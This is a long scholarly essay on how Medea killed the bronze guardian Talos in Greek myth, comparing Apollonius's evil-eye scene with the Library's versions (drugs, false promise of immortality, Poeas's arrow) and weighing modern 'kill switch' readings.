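# How Medea killed Talos, and whether his weak point was designed

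## The story, its sources and their dates

Talos is a bronze man in Greek mythology who guards the island of Crete. He runs around the coast three times a day and throws rocks at ships that try to land. Ancient writers and painters connect his death with the voyage of the Argonauts, the heroes who sailed with Jason on the *Argo* to Colchis, at the eastern end of the Black Sea, and brought back the Golden Fleece. These writers and painters disagree about how he died, but most attribute his death to Medea, the sorceress who sailed home with Jason. The two fullest accounts both place his weak point at his ankle.

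Some modern readers see this weak point as a kill switch, built in so that an authorised person could stop Talos, or as an exploitable flaw that his maker never intended and an opponent found. Others focus on a version in which Medea offers Talos immortality, and read it as the defeat of an artificial being through its own desires. All of these readings depend on Talos having been made by somebody, and on details of his death that differ between the ancient sources.

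### The encounter at Crete

The *Argo* reaches Crete on its way home with the fleece. Talos sees the ship close inshore and pelts it with stones, so the crew cannot land. He dies when his ichor, the fluid he has instead of blood, drains out at his ankle or, in one version, when an archer shoots him there. The Argonauts spend one night on the island and sail on.

Medea is the daughter of Aeetes, king of Colchis. Her drugs helped Jason win the fleece from her father, and she then fled with him. The fullest prose summary of the voyage is in *The Library* of Apollodorus, a handbook of myths that James Frazer edited and translated in 1921. In it, before the ship reaches Crete, Medea kills her brother and cuts him to pieces so that Aeetes will stop to gather the limbs, and she marries Jason on the island of the Phaeacians. Poeas, a much less important figure, is an archer in the crew, better known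 as the father of Philoctetes, the great bowman of the Trojan War. He enters the story of Talos in one short sentence of the *Library*.

Films and handbooks usually make Talos a giant, though no surviving ancient text calls him one outright. E. V. Rieu's translation of the epic poet Apollonius, which the online myth collection Theoi reprints, has "a bronze giant" where the Greek has only "Talos, of bronze". Elsewhere in the poem, Apollonius suggests Talos's size by comparing his fall to that of a huge pine. The Dickinson College Commentaries, an online university edition, point out that he uses the same adjective for the monstrous serpent at Colchis.

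### Ichor

The word "ichor" comes from Homer, who uses it for the fluid that the immortal gods have instead of blood. In the fifth book of the *Iliad*, the warrior Diomedes stabs the goddess Aphrodite in the hand, and ichor flows from the wound. Homer explains that the gods eat no bread and drink no wine, and for that reason have no blood and are called immortals.

Apollonius uses the word "ichor" more loosely. Earlier in his poem, the ichor of Prometheus, the Titan whom Zeus chained to a rock, drips onto the Caucasus, and a magic plant grows from it. The Dickinson College Commentaries accordingly gloss the word as the fluid in the veins of the gods and of giants such as Talos.

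Greek doctors also used the word "ichor" for a watery discharge from a wound or an ulcer. Clement of Alexandria, a Christian writer of around 200 AD, set this medical sense against the poetic one when he attacked the pagan gods. He argued that if the gods have wounds they have blood, and that the ichor of the poets is worse than blood, because people use the word for rotten blood. The medical sense may also be present in Apollonius. The classicist Michael Knierim (2026), in *The Bloody Syrinx*, connects Apollonius's description of the wound with Numenius, a physician who wrote verse, and notes that Nicander, a poet with medical interests, later drew on both men when he described wounds. Educated readers in Alexandria could have associated the word with medicine as well as with the gods.

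Talos's ichor is limited evidence of what he is. By Homer's logic, a being with ichor should be unable to die, but Talos dies. Apollonius's Medea leaves open whether he is immortal, telling the crew that she can overcome him, bronze or not, unless his life is everlasting. The version in which she promises him immortality makes sense only if he believes he is mortal. Ichor sets him apart from ordinary men but does not make him a god. Nor is it evidence that he is a machine, since in every use it is the fluid of a living body.

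### Born or made

The ancient sources contain two main accounts of where Talos came from. In Apollonius, he is the last survivor of a race of bronze men who sprang from ash trees. The bronze race goes back to the poet Hesiod, who wrote around 700 BC and placed it before the age of the heroes. Zeus gave Talos to Europa, the princess he had carried off to Crete, to guard the island. In this account nobody built Talos, and Zeus only gave him his job.

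In one English version of Apollonius, Talos's body and limbs were "fashioned" of bronze, which suggests that someone made him. The Greek verb, *tetukto*, can mean "fashioned", but in epic it often just means "was", and Rieu's translation has "were brazen". It would be rash to conclude from this verb that Talos had a maker, since the same passage has just said that his race was born from ash trees.

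The second account appears in the *Library*, next to the first. Apollodorus writes that some say Talos belonged to the bronze race, and others that he "was given to Minos by Hephaestus". Minos is the king of Crete and Hephaestus is the smith of the gods. Apollodorus does not say that Hephaestus made Talos, and Ancient World Magazine's *Talos, the bronze guardian* correctly treats this as something the gift suggests. The inference is fair, since a bronze man given by a divine smith is most naturally the smith's own work. Apollodorus does not choose between the two origins.

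Other texts do say that Talos was made. In *Zeus*, a vast study of Greek religion, A. B. Cook (1914) sorted the accounts of Talos's origin by source and found a third version, in which Hephaestus made Talos and Zeus gave him to Europa. For the making, Cook cites a marginal note on the *Odyssey* and Eustathius, a twelfth-century Byzantine commentator. He also cites Apollonius, who supports only the gift to Europa.

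Simonides, a lyric poet who died in about 468 BC, may be an earlier source. Cook records two stories that later writers attribute to him. In one, Talos lived in Sardinia before he came to Crete. He killed many Sardinians, who grinned as they died, and this was supposed to explain the phrase "sardonic smile". In the other, Talos, whom Hephaestus had wrought in bronze, leapt into a fire and then clasped the Sardinians to his hot body. If "wrought" goes back to Simonides, a manufactured Talos is about two centuries older than Apollonius's poem. But Simonides's verses on Talos are lost, and we have only paraphrases by compilers who worked hundreds of years later. Any of them could easily have added the detail that Hephaestus made Talos.

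A minority view, based on half a sentence in the *Library*, is that Talos was a bull. Cook notes that older editors read the word for "bull" there as a proper name, Tauros.

### The witnesses

Besides Simonides, several sources matter. Sophocles, the Athenian tragedian, mentioned Talos in a play called *Daedalus*. According to *Sophocles' Daedalus*, an entry in APGRD, Oxford's archive of ancient performance, the play was probably a satyr drama, a burlesque with a chorus of satyrs, and very little of it remains. Three painted vases show Talos dying, and Knierim dates two of them to between 440 and 400 BC. Apollonius wrote the *Argonautica*, his epic about the voyage, in the third century BC, when he was head of the royal library at Alexandria. The *Library* is attributed to Apollodorus, but its real author is unknown. Ancient World Magazine dates it to the first or second century AD.

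The scholia are notes that ancient and medieval readers left in the margins of manuscripts. They are hard to date, because a medieval scribe may have copied a remark by a much earlier scholar. Commentary on Apollonius had begun by the reign of Augustus, with the grammarian Theon. The scholia are often the only record of a lost work, and much of what we know about Talos in Sophocles comes from a scholiast explaining Apollonius.

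| Witness | Date | What survives | Does it record his death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonides | c. 556–468 BC | Later paraphrases of stories about Talos and the Sardinians | No |
| Sophocles, *Daedalus* | 5th century BC | A few fragments and a report in the scholia | Apparently: the report concerns a bolt at the ankle, his fated weak point |
| Three vases | c. 440–400 BC | Paintings, one of them in pieces | Yes |
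| Apollonius, *Argonautica* 4.1638–1688 | Mid-3rd century BC | The whole scene | Yes, one death |
| *Library* 1.9.26 | 1st or 2nd century AD | The whole passage | Yes, three deaths |
| Scholia | From the 1st century BC or later, in medieval copies | Notes on Apollonius, Homer and Plato | Yes, at second hand |

Frazer's notes to Apollodorus list several further mentions, including passages in the geographer Agatharchides, the satirist Lucian and a late epic attributed to Orpheus. Simonides is the earliest source in the table, but too little survives to tell whether he connected Talos with the Argonauts. Later writers also cite two other early poets, Cinaethon of Sparta and Ibycus, but only for Talos's family tree and for a love affair with Rhadamanthus, a mythical king of Crete.

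The *Library* gives three versions of Talos's death and attributes each to unnamed people who "say" so. In one, Medea drives him mad with drugs. In another, she promises to make him immortal and then draws a bronze nail from his vein. In the third, Poeas shoots him in the ankle. Apollonius gives a fourth version, in which Medea stands on the deck of the ship and overcomes Talos with a hostile gaze, after which he grazes his ankle on a rock.

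The table gives the dates of the surviving sources, and the stories can be far older. The nail is the clearest example. Knierim points out that two of the vases already show a bolt at the ankle, well over a century before Apollonius wrote. Apollonius has no nail, only a membrane, a thin layer of skin, covering the vein. The nail then appears in the *Library*, three centuries or more after him. On this evidence the later text has the older detail, and Apollonius seems to have deliberately replaced it with the membrane.

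### Why there is no true version to recover

Treating one of the four accounts of Talos's death as correct and the other three as mistakes makes sense only if there was an original story. Scholars treat the manuscripts of a single work this way. Scribes miscopied the author's text, so an editor compares the copies to get closer to what the author wrote.

Greek myths had no sacred text, and audiences expected poets and painters to rework a known story for a new occasion. Pausanias, who wrote a guide to Greece in the second century AD, remarks in a passage included in Theoi's entry on Talos that Greek legends generally exist in different forms. He had just reported a family tree in which Talos is the father of Hephaestus, the smith who is said elsewhere to have made him. The *Minos*, a dialogue attributed to Plato in antiquity, leaves out the marvels altogether. As Cook notes, its Talos goes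 round the villages of Crete three times a year, carrying the laws of Minos on bronze tablets. This version keeps the bronze and the number three but uses them differently.

The *Library* evidently draws on other tellings besides that of Apollonius, since its voyage differs from his in ways that careless copying would not explain. Frazer's notes to Apollodorus record the differences. Apollonius sends the Argonauts to Libya, then to Crete, and then to the little island of Anaphe, where Apollo rescues them from darkness. In the *Library* they reach Anaphe before Crete, and the long Libyan episode is missing.

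This is inconvenient for modern readers who want a designed Talos, and so want a maker, a nail and a trick in the same story. The *Library* mentions all three on one page but does not say that they belong together. It states the nail as a fact about his body, whatever his origin. Hephaestus appears in one list of things that people say and the false promise in another, and nothing in the text indicates that the people who told of the smith also told of the promise.

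Retellings often combine details from different versions. The mythology site Maicar gives Talos both the membrane of Apollonius and the stopper of the *Library*, describing a red vein under a thin skin and, in the same place, a nail for Medea to pull out. The habit is old. A scholiast whom Knierim quotes explains that Talos had a *syrinx* at his ankle with a membrane around it, and that *syrinx* means the bolt. The word ordinarily means a pipe or tube, and Apollonius had used it for the vein. The scholiast then describes the bolt in Sophocles, which he seems to have read back into Apollonius's poem, where there is no bolt.

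## The epic account: Medea kills Talos with her gaze

Apollonius tells the death of Talos in fifty-six lines near the end of the fourth and last book of the *Argonautica*. In his version Medea never touches Talos. This is her last act in the poem, so many readers have treated the scene as a guide to the woman she will become in Euripides's tragedy, where she poisons Jason's new bride and murders her own children.

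### The scene at the harbour

The crew have recently lost two men in Libya, and after the wind dropped they rowed all night, all the next day and into a second night. They reach Crete in need of water. As they come in to the anchorage at Dicte, Talos breaks rocks off the cliff to drive them away.

Apollonius Rhodius interrupts the story here to describe Talos's body. In R. C. Seaton's 1912 translation of *The Argonautica*, Talos is invulnerable bronze except for a blood-red vein under the sinew at his ankle. Apollonius calls the vein a *syrinx haimatoessa*. It is covered by a *leptos hymēn*, a thin membrane, which for Talos is the boundary between life and death. *Haimatoessa* means "bloody", but the fluid that comes out some thirty lines later is ichor, and Apollonius does not explain the discrepancy.

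By this point in the poem, a small leg wound has already killed a strong man. About a hundred lines earlier, the seer Mopsus treads on a Libyan snake, which bites him between the shin and the calf. Apollonius says its venom is fatal even when the teeth only graze the skin. Mopsus goes numb and collapses, and his friends have to bury him quickly because his flesh is already rotting.

The crew back away from the rocks in fright and are about to give up on Crete when Medea tells them to hold the ship just out of range. They rest on their oars and wait to see what she plans to do. She holds a fold of her purple robe over both cheeks and goes up on the deck, while Jason leads her by the hand between the rowing benches.

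On deck, Medea sings to the Keres, the death-spirits, whom Apollonius calls devourers of life and swift hounds of Hades. They circle in the air and swoop on the living. She calls on them three times with songs and three times with prayers. Then she turns her mind to evil, bewitches the eyes of Talos with her own hostile eyes, grinds her teeth in fury and sends out phantoms against him. Here Apollonius breaks off to exclaim to Zeus that harm can evidently reach people from a distance.

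Medea uses no drugs against Talos. Powers (2002), in *Magic, Wonder and Scientific Explanation in Apollonius*, stresses how far this departs from her earlier magic, which depended on a box of potions. When she put the serpent of Colchis to sleep, for example, she sang to the god Sleep and also sprinkled a potion over its eyes with a sprig of juniper. Yet Apollonius calls her *polypharmakos*, "of the many drugs", in this scene. He had introduced her with the same adjective in Book 3, before giving her name, so he may simply be recalling that introduction. He may also be reminding his readers of a version in which she did drug Talos, as she does in one of the deaths in the *Library*, but the scene makes sense without it.

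As Talos keeps heaving up stones to keep the ship out, he grazes his ankle on a sharp point of rock, and the ichor pours out like molten lead. He stays on his feet for a little while on the jutting cliff. Apollonius compares him to a huge pine that woodcutters have left half cut through on a mountain when they go home. The night wind shakes the tree until it snaps at the base and falls. The Dickinson College Commentaries note that Homer often gives falling warriors a simile of this kind, so Talos dies with some of the dignity of a hero. The simile also suits the manner of his death, since the tree breaks at the foot while the people who damaged it are far away.

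At dawn the next day the crew build a shrine to Minoan Athena, draw water and leave. None of them mentions what Medea has done.

### What Medea knows about Talos

In a five-line speech, Medea tells the crew that she thinks she can subdue this man for them by herself, whoever he is, even if his body is bronze all through, unless his life is unwearying too. She tells them to keep the ship where it is, out of range of the rocks, until he gives way to her.

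Readers have just heard about Talos's race, job and vein, but Medea seems to know less. She does not use his name, and "whoever he is" suggests that she has never heard of him. Her next phrase is more revealing, because speaking of Talos as bronze all through would be odd if she knew about the vein. One spot on his ankle is not bronze, and he is about to receive a fatal wound there.

We shouldn't put too much weight on one phrase, because Apollonius borrowed it. The Dickinson College Commentaries trace it to the twentieth book of the *Iliad*, where Aeneas says that Achilles would not easily beat him even if he claimed to be all bronze. Aeneas is speaking figuratively, but Medea applies the phrase to Talos, for whom it is almost literally true. Apollonius may have cared more about the joke than about showing what Medea knew.

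Her condition is better evidence. Talos must not have an *akamatos aiōn*, an unwearying or everlasting life, which means he must be able to die. She sets no condition about a vulnerable spot, and as far as the speech goes, she would try the same thing on a bronze man without one. Apollonius repeats her adjective at the end of the scene, when Talos sways on feet that are still *akamatos* and then falls, strengthless. His fall shows that her condition was met, because his life was not *akamatos* even though his feet were.

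The natural reading is that Medea does not know about the vein, or at least that her attack does not require her to know. She aims at Talos's eyes, and only the narrator mentions the ankle. However, the crew wait to see what *mētis* she will carry out, and *mētis* is the word for the cunning of Odysseus. In the *Library*, Medea knows exactly where to find the nail, so readers familiar with such a version could have assumed that this Medea was keeping a secret, though she never uses it.

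Apollonius does not explain how Medea's look at Talos's eyes leads to a wound in his ankle. He says that Talos gave way to the power of Medea, and then that Talos grazed his ankle while lifting stones, but only an ordinary "and" connects the two statements. He has no word for dizziness, confusion or stumbling. Three scholars supply the connection themselves. Powers says that Medea's anger befuddles Talos and makes him lose his balance. Richard Buxton, in *How Medea Moves*, says that her stare unsteadies the movements of a runner who normally never tires. Sarah Cassidy (2019), in *Wedding Imagery in the Talos Episode*, likewise says that Medea causes him to scrape his heel.

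Still, the inference is sound. Medea had told the crew to wait until Talos would "yield to be subdued", and Apollonius repeats the phrase immediately after the gaze, before he mentions the ankle. If the graze were just luck, Talos would not have yielded to her. So Medea causes his death, but he inflicts the wound himself, in a place she did not choose.

Apollonius's account therefore fits poorly with the idea that the vein is an exploitable flaw. The weakness is real and fatal, but Medea does not find it or deliberately use it. The account fits the idea of a kill switch no better, because Apollonius's Talos has no maker and the membrane is not something that a person with the right knowledge could open and close.

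### How a look could kill

Most scholars identify Medea's weapon as the evil eye, a hostile or envious look believed to injure its target at a distance. Apollonius uses the verb *megairō* for what she does to Talos's eyes. In Homer it means "to grudge" or "to envy", and it normally keeps that meaning later, so "bewitch" is an unusual sense. Apollonius probably chose it because envy was the emotion Greeks most often blamed for the evil eye. Readers could also have heard in it the name of Megaera, one of the Furies.

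But Medea does not envy Talos, and as Knierim remarks, she has no ordinary reason to hate him. She has to produce the hatred she needs to attack him. This may be why she sings and prays to the Keres and turns her mind to evil, which the Greek describes as something she actively does.

Scholars disagree about why she covers her cheeks. Hermann Fränkel, in his 1968 book of notes on the poem, thought she was concentrating her magic on Talos. Matthew Dickie, in *Talos Bewitched* (1990), argued she was shielding the crew from her eyes, and collected ancient parallels. Apollonius gives no reason. The robe covers the sides of her face and leaves the front open, which would serve either purpose.

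He does say that *aidēla deikēla*, which Seaton translates as "baneful phantoms", come out of her. Dickie and Powers both discuss these phantoms in connection with Democritus, the fifth-century BC philosopher who taught that everything consists of atoms moving in empty space. Democritus thought that thin films of atoms, *eidola*, continually peel off the surface of every object and keep its shape as they travel, and that we see the object when they reach our eyes. On this theory, a person's look can hurt someone only if something material crosses the space between them.

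Plutarch, writing around 100 AD, shows how the theory could account for the evil eye. In his *Table Talk* (5.7), some dinner guests laugh at the idea. The host objects that many real effects have no known cause, so not knowing the cause is a poor reason to deny the effect. Plutarch himself suggests that bodies constantly give off streams of particles, above all through the eyes, and that a mind full of envy affects the body and so poisons what the eyes give off. Another guest says Democritus held that envious people send out eidola loaded with malice, which settle on the victim and harm both body and mind.

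That is very close to what Medea does, but Plutarch lived more than three centuries after Apollonius, so his account can't show what Apollonius had read. The best evidence that Apollonius drew on Democritus is the noun *deikēla*. An ancient note in the scholia explains it as "eidola" or "apparitions", which Cassidy takes as a sign that the commentator knew of atomism. A Byzantine dictionary also records *deikelon*, a form of the same word, as Democritus's own term for an emanation that resembles the thing it comes from. Apollonius could have chosen from plenty of more common words for a ghost or a vision.

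The adjective *aidēlos* is less helpful, because it can mean "destructive" or "unseen", and Knierim gives both. Unseen phantoms would suit films of atoms, which are too fine to notice. But Knierim thinks that Talos sees the phantoms, which would make them closer to terrifying hallucinations.

Cassidy raises a more general doubt, that Medea's actions do not clearly match any surviving account of the evil eye, though she admits that the emission of particles resembles Plutarch's account. Her doubt is reasonable, because an envious neighbour in Plutarch does harm by looking, perhaps without intending it, whereas Medea performs a ritual, calls up spirits and works herself into a rage. If this is the evil eye, Apollonius has turned something people feared in everyday life into a deliberate attack.

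It is unclear whether he believed in the physics. In his exclamation to Zeus, he says that great amazement stirs in his mind if it is true that death comes to us not only from diseases and blows, and that someone can hurt us from far off. "If it is true" is a fair translation of the Greek *ei dē*, but after an expression of wonder the same words can simply mean "that". The Dickinson College Commentaries call the exclamation mock astonishment.

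I think that is nearly right, though "mock" may be too strong. The vocabulary of the phantoms is too specific to be decoration, and the exclamation raises the question Democritus's theory was meant to answer, namely how anything can harm us without touching us. But Apollonius does not give the answer. He sends the Keres through the air alongside the eidola, and an atomist would have no use for the Keres. Apollonius also says he feels *thambos*, amazement, whereas Cicero reports that Democritus often described the best state of mind as *athambia*, freedom from terror or amazement. Finally, four lines after the poet marvels that people can perish from something other than disease and blows, Talos dies from an injury, which a sceptical reader could attribute entirely to a sharp rock.

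Apollonius plays with the theory by describing the magic in words that a learned reader would recognise as scientific, then reacting to it as if he had never heard the explanation.

### Stillness, a wedding and a set of pipes

Recent critics have found further patterns in the scene, and some have more support in the Greek than others.

Buxton focuses on movement. In his reading, Medea cannot keep still for most of the poem. When the Argonauts first see her, she is going from room to room looking for her sister. Once she falls in love, her eyes dart about, her colour comes and goes, and she walks to her door and back. She is in control of herself on three occasions: when she drives out to bring Jason a protective drug, when she puts the serpent to sleep, and when she destroys Talos. In the last two, she also controls how another creature moves. Buxton calls her "the unmoved mover", Aristotle's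 name for the god who sets the universe in motion without moving. He also quotes the earlier philosopher Xenophanes, whose god stays in one place and shakes all things by thought alone.

Talos fits this account, since his work is to run round Crete and he ends by swaying on the spot. The account also has a basis in real Greek magic. Surviving spells often aim to bind or hobble a victim, and archaeologists have found small lead figures twisted or pierced for the same purpose. The text gives less support for Medea's own stillness. Apollonius does not say that she stands motionless or that her stare is steady. He has her walk to the deck, plead with the Keres (on her knees, in Seaton's version), grind her teeth and rage. She may be in control despite her fury, but "composed" is Buxton's word for her. Buxton also finds it far from clear that ancient magicians had to be still for their spells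 to work, and he suspects that the emphasis on stillness is peculiar to Apollonius.

Cassidy reads the scene as the last in a series of wedding allusions in the third and fourth books. Jason leads Medea by the hand, as an Athenian husband or father accompanied a bride, and she covers her face. The benches she passes between are *klēides*, a word that also means door bolts. *Hymēn*, the word for the membrane, is also the cry that Greeks raised at weddings, and it is closely related to *hymenaios*, the wedding song. According to Knierim's summary of Cassidy's argument, Talos stands for Achilles, whom Medea was to marry in the underworld, and the wound at the ankle is a bad omen for both of her husbands.

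Jason's hand is the strongest part of this argument. Apollonius did not need Jason to lead Medea by the hand across a ship, yet he spends a line and a half on it. At the end of Euripides's play, Jason stands outside bolted doors and Medea tells him that his hand will never touch her again, so a reader who knows the play has good reason to notice the gesture. The word for "bench" is much weaker evidence because it is the normal word for one. Cassidy herself lists eleven places in the *Odyssey* where it simply means a bench.

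The veil is doubtful as well. Medea uses her robe, a garment that men also wear in this poem, and she covered her face with it in the same way when she ran away from home. Cassidy concedes that nobody mentions Achilles's vulnerable heel before the Roman poet Statius, more than three hundred years after Apollonius, although scholars generally think the idea is older. If they are wrong, an ankle wound would not have made Apollonius's first readers think of Achilles.

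Some critics see a suggestion of virginity in *hymēn*, the word for the thin membrane that Talos loses. But the historian Giulia Sissa has argued that the Greeks had no concept of the hymen in our sense. The first surviving medical writer to discuss such a membrane is Soranus, in the second century AD, and he denies that it exists. Cassidy replies that a reader could still connect the word with weddings, whatever doctors thought, and Knierim adds that Soranus must have been arguing against someone who believed in the membrane. Both replies are reasonable, but they support an allusion to a wedding song better than an anatomical one.

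Knierim goes further and treats both nouns as puns about poetry. *Syrinx*, the vein, is also the ordinary word for panpipes, the instrument of the herdsmen in Theocritus' poems. *Leptos*, "thin", is the word Callimachus, the leading poet of Alexandria, used to praise a refined style. Knierim therefore thinks the anatomical phrases also mean "bloody panpipes" and "a refined wedding song". He connects them with Polyphemus, the one-eyed giant whom Odysseus blinded. Theocritus had turned Polyphemus into a lovesick young shepherd who plays the syrinx, sings to the sea nymph Galatea, and has found that song is the only effective drug for love. On this view, when Medea, the woman of many drugs, kills a giant who has a syrinx in his ankle, she rejects the gentle cure and chooses violence.

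Talos almost certainly recalls the Cyclops. Both throw rocks at a departing ship with a clever opponent on board, and an ancient commentator already linked the two passages. It is less clear whether Talos recalls Theocritus's version as well as Homer's. Knierim's best argument that he does is that *syrinx* and *leptos hymēn* stand at the beginning of successive lines, which in his opinion effectively rules out chance. That seems too confident, because both terms have a plain medical sense that the passage needs, and two terms at the start of two lines are a small sample.

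He also emphasizes the verb *tēkomai*, "melt", which Theocritus often uses of people wasting away from love. Apollonius uses it only three times, once of Medea when she has fallen in love with Jason. But in the death of Talos, the verb describes the lead to which his ichor is compared, so it connects him with the language of love only indirectly.

This method allows rival interpretations. M. M. DeForest, whose book on the poem appeared in 1994, had already read Talos as a symbol of poetry, but she took him for the long, heavy epic that Callimachus disliked, and his death for a victory of the refined style. The same dying giant can hardly be good evidence for both readings, though Knierim says in passing that Medea has symbolically destroyed giant epic. His observation about the double meanings is still valuable. *Syrinx* was an unusual word for a vein, as the scholiast's confusion suggests.

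### Was the killing justified?

Scholars have argued for decades about whether Apollonius wants us to approve of the killing. Knierim lists three on each side. Fränkel thought Medea acted unselfishly for an exhausted crew, and that the hatred she took on for the occasion did not change her character permanently. Anatole Mori thinks she was right to act because Talos attacked without provocation. Guido Paduano also takes a favourable view, but does not think the killing was necessary. On the other side, Amy Rose argues that Talos was doing his duty and that readers would identify with him as a victim. Barbara Pavlock calls his death a "misfortune" and Medea "destructive to society". Marco Fantuzzi holds that Apollonius rejects her dark magic, her passions and her unnecessary attack.

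Part of the disagreement is about whether the Argonauts needed to kill Talos. Knierim argues on practical grounds that they did, since food would do them little good without drinking water, and no other landing place on Crete was safe from a guard who kept circling the island. Apollonius says that without Medea they would have been carried far from Crete, suffering from thirst and pain. Their thirst makes the killing understandable, but he never says that they would have died. The crew had already decided to leave, and Cassidy sees Medea's speech as a refusal to accept the group's decision, in a poem that generally values agreement.

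Mori's point about provocation looks different from Talos's perspective. The crew had done him no harm and only wanted to land, but Zeus had set him to guard the island, and he was following orders. Cassidy contrasts him in this respect with Homer's Cyclopes, who openly despise the laws of Zeus. Talos never leaves his post, and he is still trying to lift stones when he is wounded. It is also uncomfortable that Apollonius addresses his own cry of amazement to Zeus, who put Talos there.

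*Weird Pathos*, a conference paper on the monsters of the *Argonautica*, connects Talos with a much older model, the three-bodied giant Geryon in a poem by Stesichorus. Only fragments survive, and their most striking feature is Stesichorus's sympathy for the monster. According to the paper, scholars have long recognised a similar sympathy in Apollonius, for Talos and for the warriors who spring from the earth, so sympathy for Talos is not just a modern reaction. This counts against Mori's view, though not decisively, because a poet can pity the loser without condemning the winner.

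Apollonius had described another dead guardian about two hundred lines earlier. In Libya, where they are also desperate for water, the crew come upon the Hesperides, nymphs who are mourning the serpent that guarded their golden apples. Heracles had killed it the day before. One of the nymphs calls him a most accursed man, but in the same speech she tells the crew that he has been a great help to them, because he had kicked a spring out of the rock. They drink from it and are delighted. Apollonius gives weight to both the brutality of the killing and the water that saved the crew's lives.

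No nymphs mourn Talos, but the situation is much the same, and it favours Paduano's position over the more extreme ones. The crew benefited from his death but could have rowed on without it. Fränkel's claim that Medea's hatred left no mark on her is harder to test, because Apollonius doesn't describe her thoughts or feelings after Talos falls.

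## The prose summaries and fragments: drugs, a false promise and an arrow

The other written accounts of Talos's death are far shorter than Apollonius's. Three of them appear in two sentences of the *Library*. A fourth is a commentator's note, in the margin of Apollonius's poem, about a lost play by Sophocles. These accounts are the written source of two of the myth's best-known details, the nail and the offer of immortality.

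### A list of what people say

The compiler we call Apollodorus (not the famous scholar of that name who wrote about the gods in the second century BC) arranged the *Library* by family. The Argonauts come near the end of the first book, among the descendants of Deucalion, so Talos gets a single paragraph in a long family history.

Apollodorus attributes the different versions of the Talos story only to "some", "others" and "certain people", and he doesn't indicate which he prefers. A reader can't tell whether a given "some" stands for a famous tragedy, a local story or a line in an older handbook. Apollodorus could name his sources when he wanted to. A few pages later, he reports four opinions about the parentage of Argus, the watchman with eyes all over his body, and assigns them to Pherecydes, Asclepiades, Cercops and Acusilaus.

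Apollodorus describes, without a "some say", a single vein (*phleba mian*) running from Talos's neck down to his ankles and closed by a bronze nail (*hēlos*). The verb *diēreisto* means only that the nail was firmly in place, and its form doesn't indicate who put it there. Frazer's translation, "rammed home", suggests a hammer. Apollodorus doesn't specify which leg the nail was in. The one vein runs to "the ankles", in the plural, which may just be a way of saying how far down it went.

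The nail's position in Apollodorus depends on one letter. Frazer's text puts it at the *terma* (end) of the vein, but the manuscripts have *derma* (skin). An editor named Faber proposed the change, and most later editors have accepted it. Faber may well be right, because "the skin of the vein" is an odd expression and "end" fits a vein that runs from neck to ankles. But Zenobius, a collector of proverbs, also has *derma* in his version of the sentence, which makes a late copying slip less likely. If "skin" is correct, the *Library* combines a nail with something like Apollonius's membrane, and readers have to infer that the nail was at the ankle.

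Apollodorus also gives the crew less reason to kill Talos. In Apollonius they are desperate for water, and they draw it on Crete once Talos is dead. Apollodorus mentions no thirst at Crete. His Argonauts stay one night and then put in at Aegina, an island near Athens, to look for water.

### Madness by drugs

Apollodorus introduces both versions in which Medea is the killer with the words "deceived by Medea, he died". In the first, some people say that she drove Talos mad with drugs. The whole account is six words long in Greek. Apollodorus mentions no nail, ichor or wound, and he doesn't explain how a bronze man dies of madness. Talos might have injured himself while mad, much as he grazes his ankle in Apollonius after Medea's gaze. The drug might have been a poison that affected his mind before it killed him. Or Medea might have used his madness to get at the nail.

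The Greek word translated as "drugs" is also broader than the English, since a *pharmakon* can be a medicine, a poison or a magic charm. Frazer translates it as "drugs", but his note on this passage of Apollodorus refers to "the spells of Medea". If the drugs were spells, this could be a summary of Apollonius's version, where Medea also attacks Talos by magic. A compiler reducing fifty-six lines to six words would have had to leave out the Keres, the phantoms and the rock.

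The opening participle, *exapatētheis*, counts against this. It comes from an ordinary verb for tricking or cheating someone, whereas Apollonius's Medea attacks Talos from the deck with open hatred. The Greek is narrower than Frazer's translation of Apollodorus, in which she causes the death by her "wiles", a word that can cover witchcraft as well as lying.

Grammatically, the participle covers the drugs as well as the promise. On that reading, Medea tricked Talos into taking the drugs, perhaps by passing them off as something harmless. But the participle's meaning fits the promise much better, and a compiler who already had the promise in mind when he began the sentence could easily have used one word for both. The participle is therefore weak evidence that anyone told a story in which Talos swallowed a drug by mistake.

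### The promise of immortality

In the second version, Medea promised "to make immortal" (the Greek omits "him") and took out the nail, and Talos died when all his ichor ran out. Apollodorus's sentence changes construction partway through. It begins with "he died" as a plain statement and ends by repeating the death in the infinitive, which Greek uses to report what others say. He was probably condensing a longer story, and he did it clumsily.

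Apollodorus doesn't describe what Talos thought of the offer, and his sentence has no verb of wishing, hoping or fearing. He doesn't say that Talos asked for immortality, agreed to anything or knew what the nail was for. The only evidence of Talos's state of mind is the participle that opens the sentence, because if Medea deceived him, he must have believed her. The longing to live for ever or fear of death that he has in later retellings is an addition to the *Library*.

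The account of the false promise also leaves out how Medea reached Talos. It goes straight from him throwing stones at the ship to his death, without mentioning that anyone landed. To pull a nail out of his ankle, Medea has to be ashore and within reach of his foot, and he has to let her do it. Presumably the promise also persuaded him to stop throwing stones. In Apollonius, her gaze works from the deck, and an arrow could too.

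### Medea's other false cure

Shortly afterwards Medea makes a similar promise, and this time Apollodorus explains every step. Pelias, king of Iolcus in Thessaly, had sent Jason to fetch the fleece. He was convinced that the Argonauts would never return, so he drove Jason's father Aeson to suicide and killed Jason's infant brother. When Jason comes home, he asks Medea to find a way to punish Pelias. She goes to the palace and tells the king's daughters that if they cut up their father and boil him, her drugs will make him young again. To win their trust, she cuts up a ram, boils it and turns it into a lamb. The daughters believe her and kill Pelias by cutting him up and boiling him.

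The Pelias and Talos stories also share wording. Medea promises *poiēsein athanaton*, "to make immortal", to Talos and *poiēsein neon*, "to make young", in the case of Pelias. She promises to do the latter *dia pharmakōn*, "by means of drugs", the phrase Apollodorus used earlier for Talos's madness. But these are ordinary words that one writer used within a few paragraphs. He could have chosen them whatever his sources had, so they don't show that one story was modelled on the other.

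The plots are better evidence, despite an important difference. In Apollodorus, Medea deceives Pelias's daughters, who do the cutting, whereas she deceives Talos himself and draws out his nail. She also gives Talos no demonstration with a ram. Still, in both stories Medea offers to improve a body, the body is opened as a result, and the cure never comes.

Her offer would have been believable because the cure works in other stories. Frazer's notes to Apollodorus collect the examples. In the *Nostoi*, a lost epic about the Greeks' return from Troy, Medea makes Aeson young again. Pherecydes and Simonides wrote that she did the same for Jason, and in a lost play by Aeschylus she boiled the nurses of the god Dionysus and their husbands to make them young again. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses* she drains the old blood from Aeson's body and replaces it with a magic brew.

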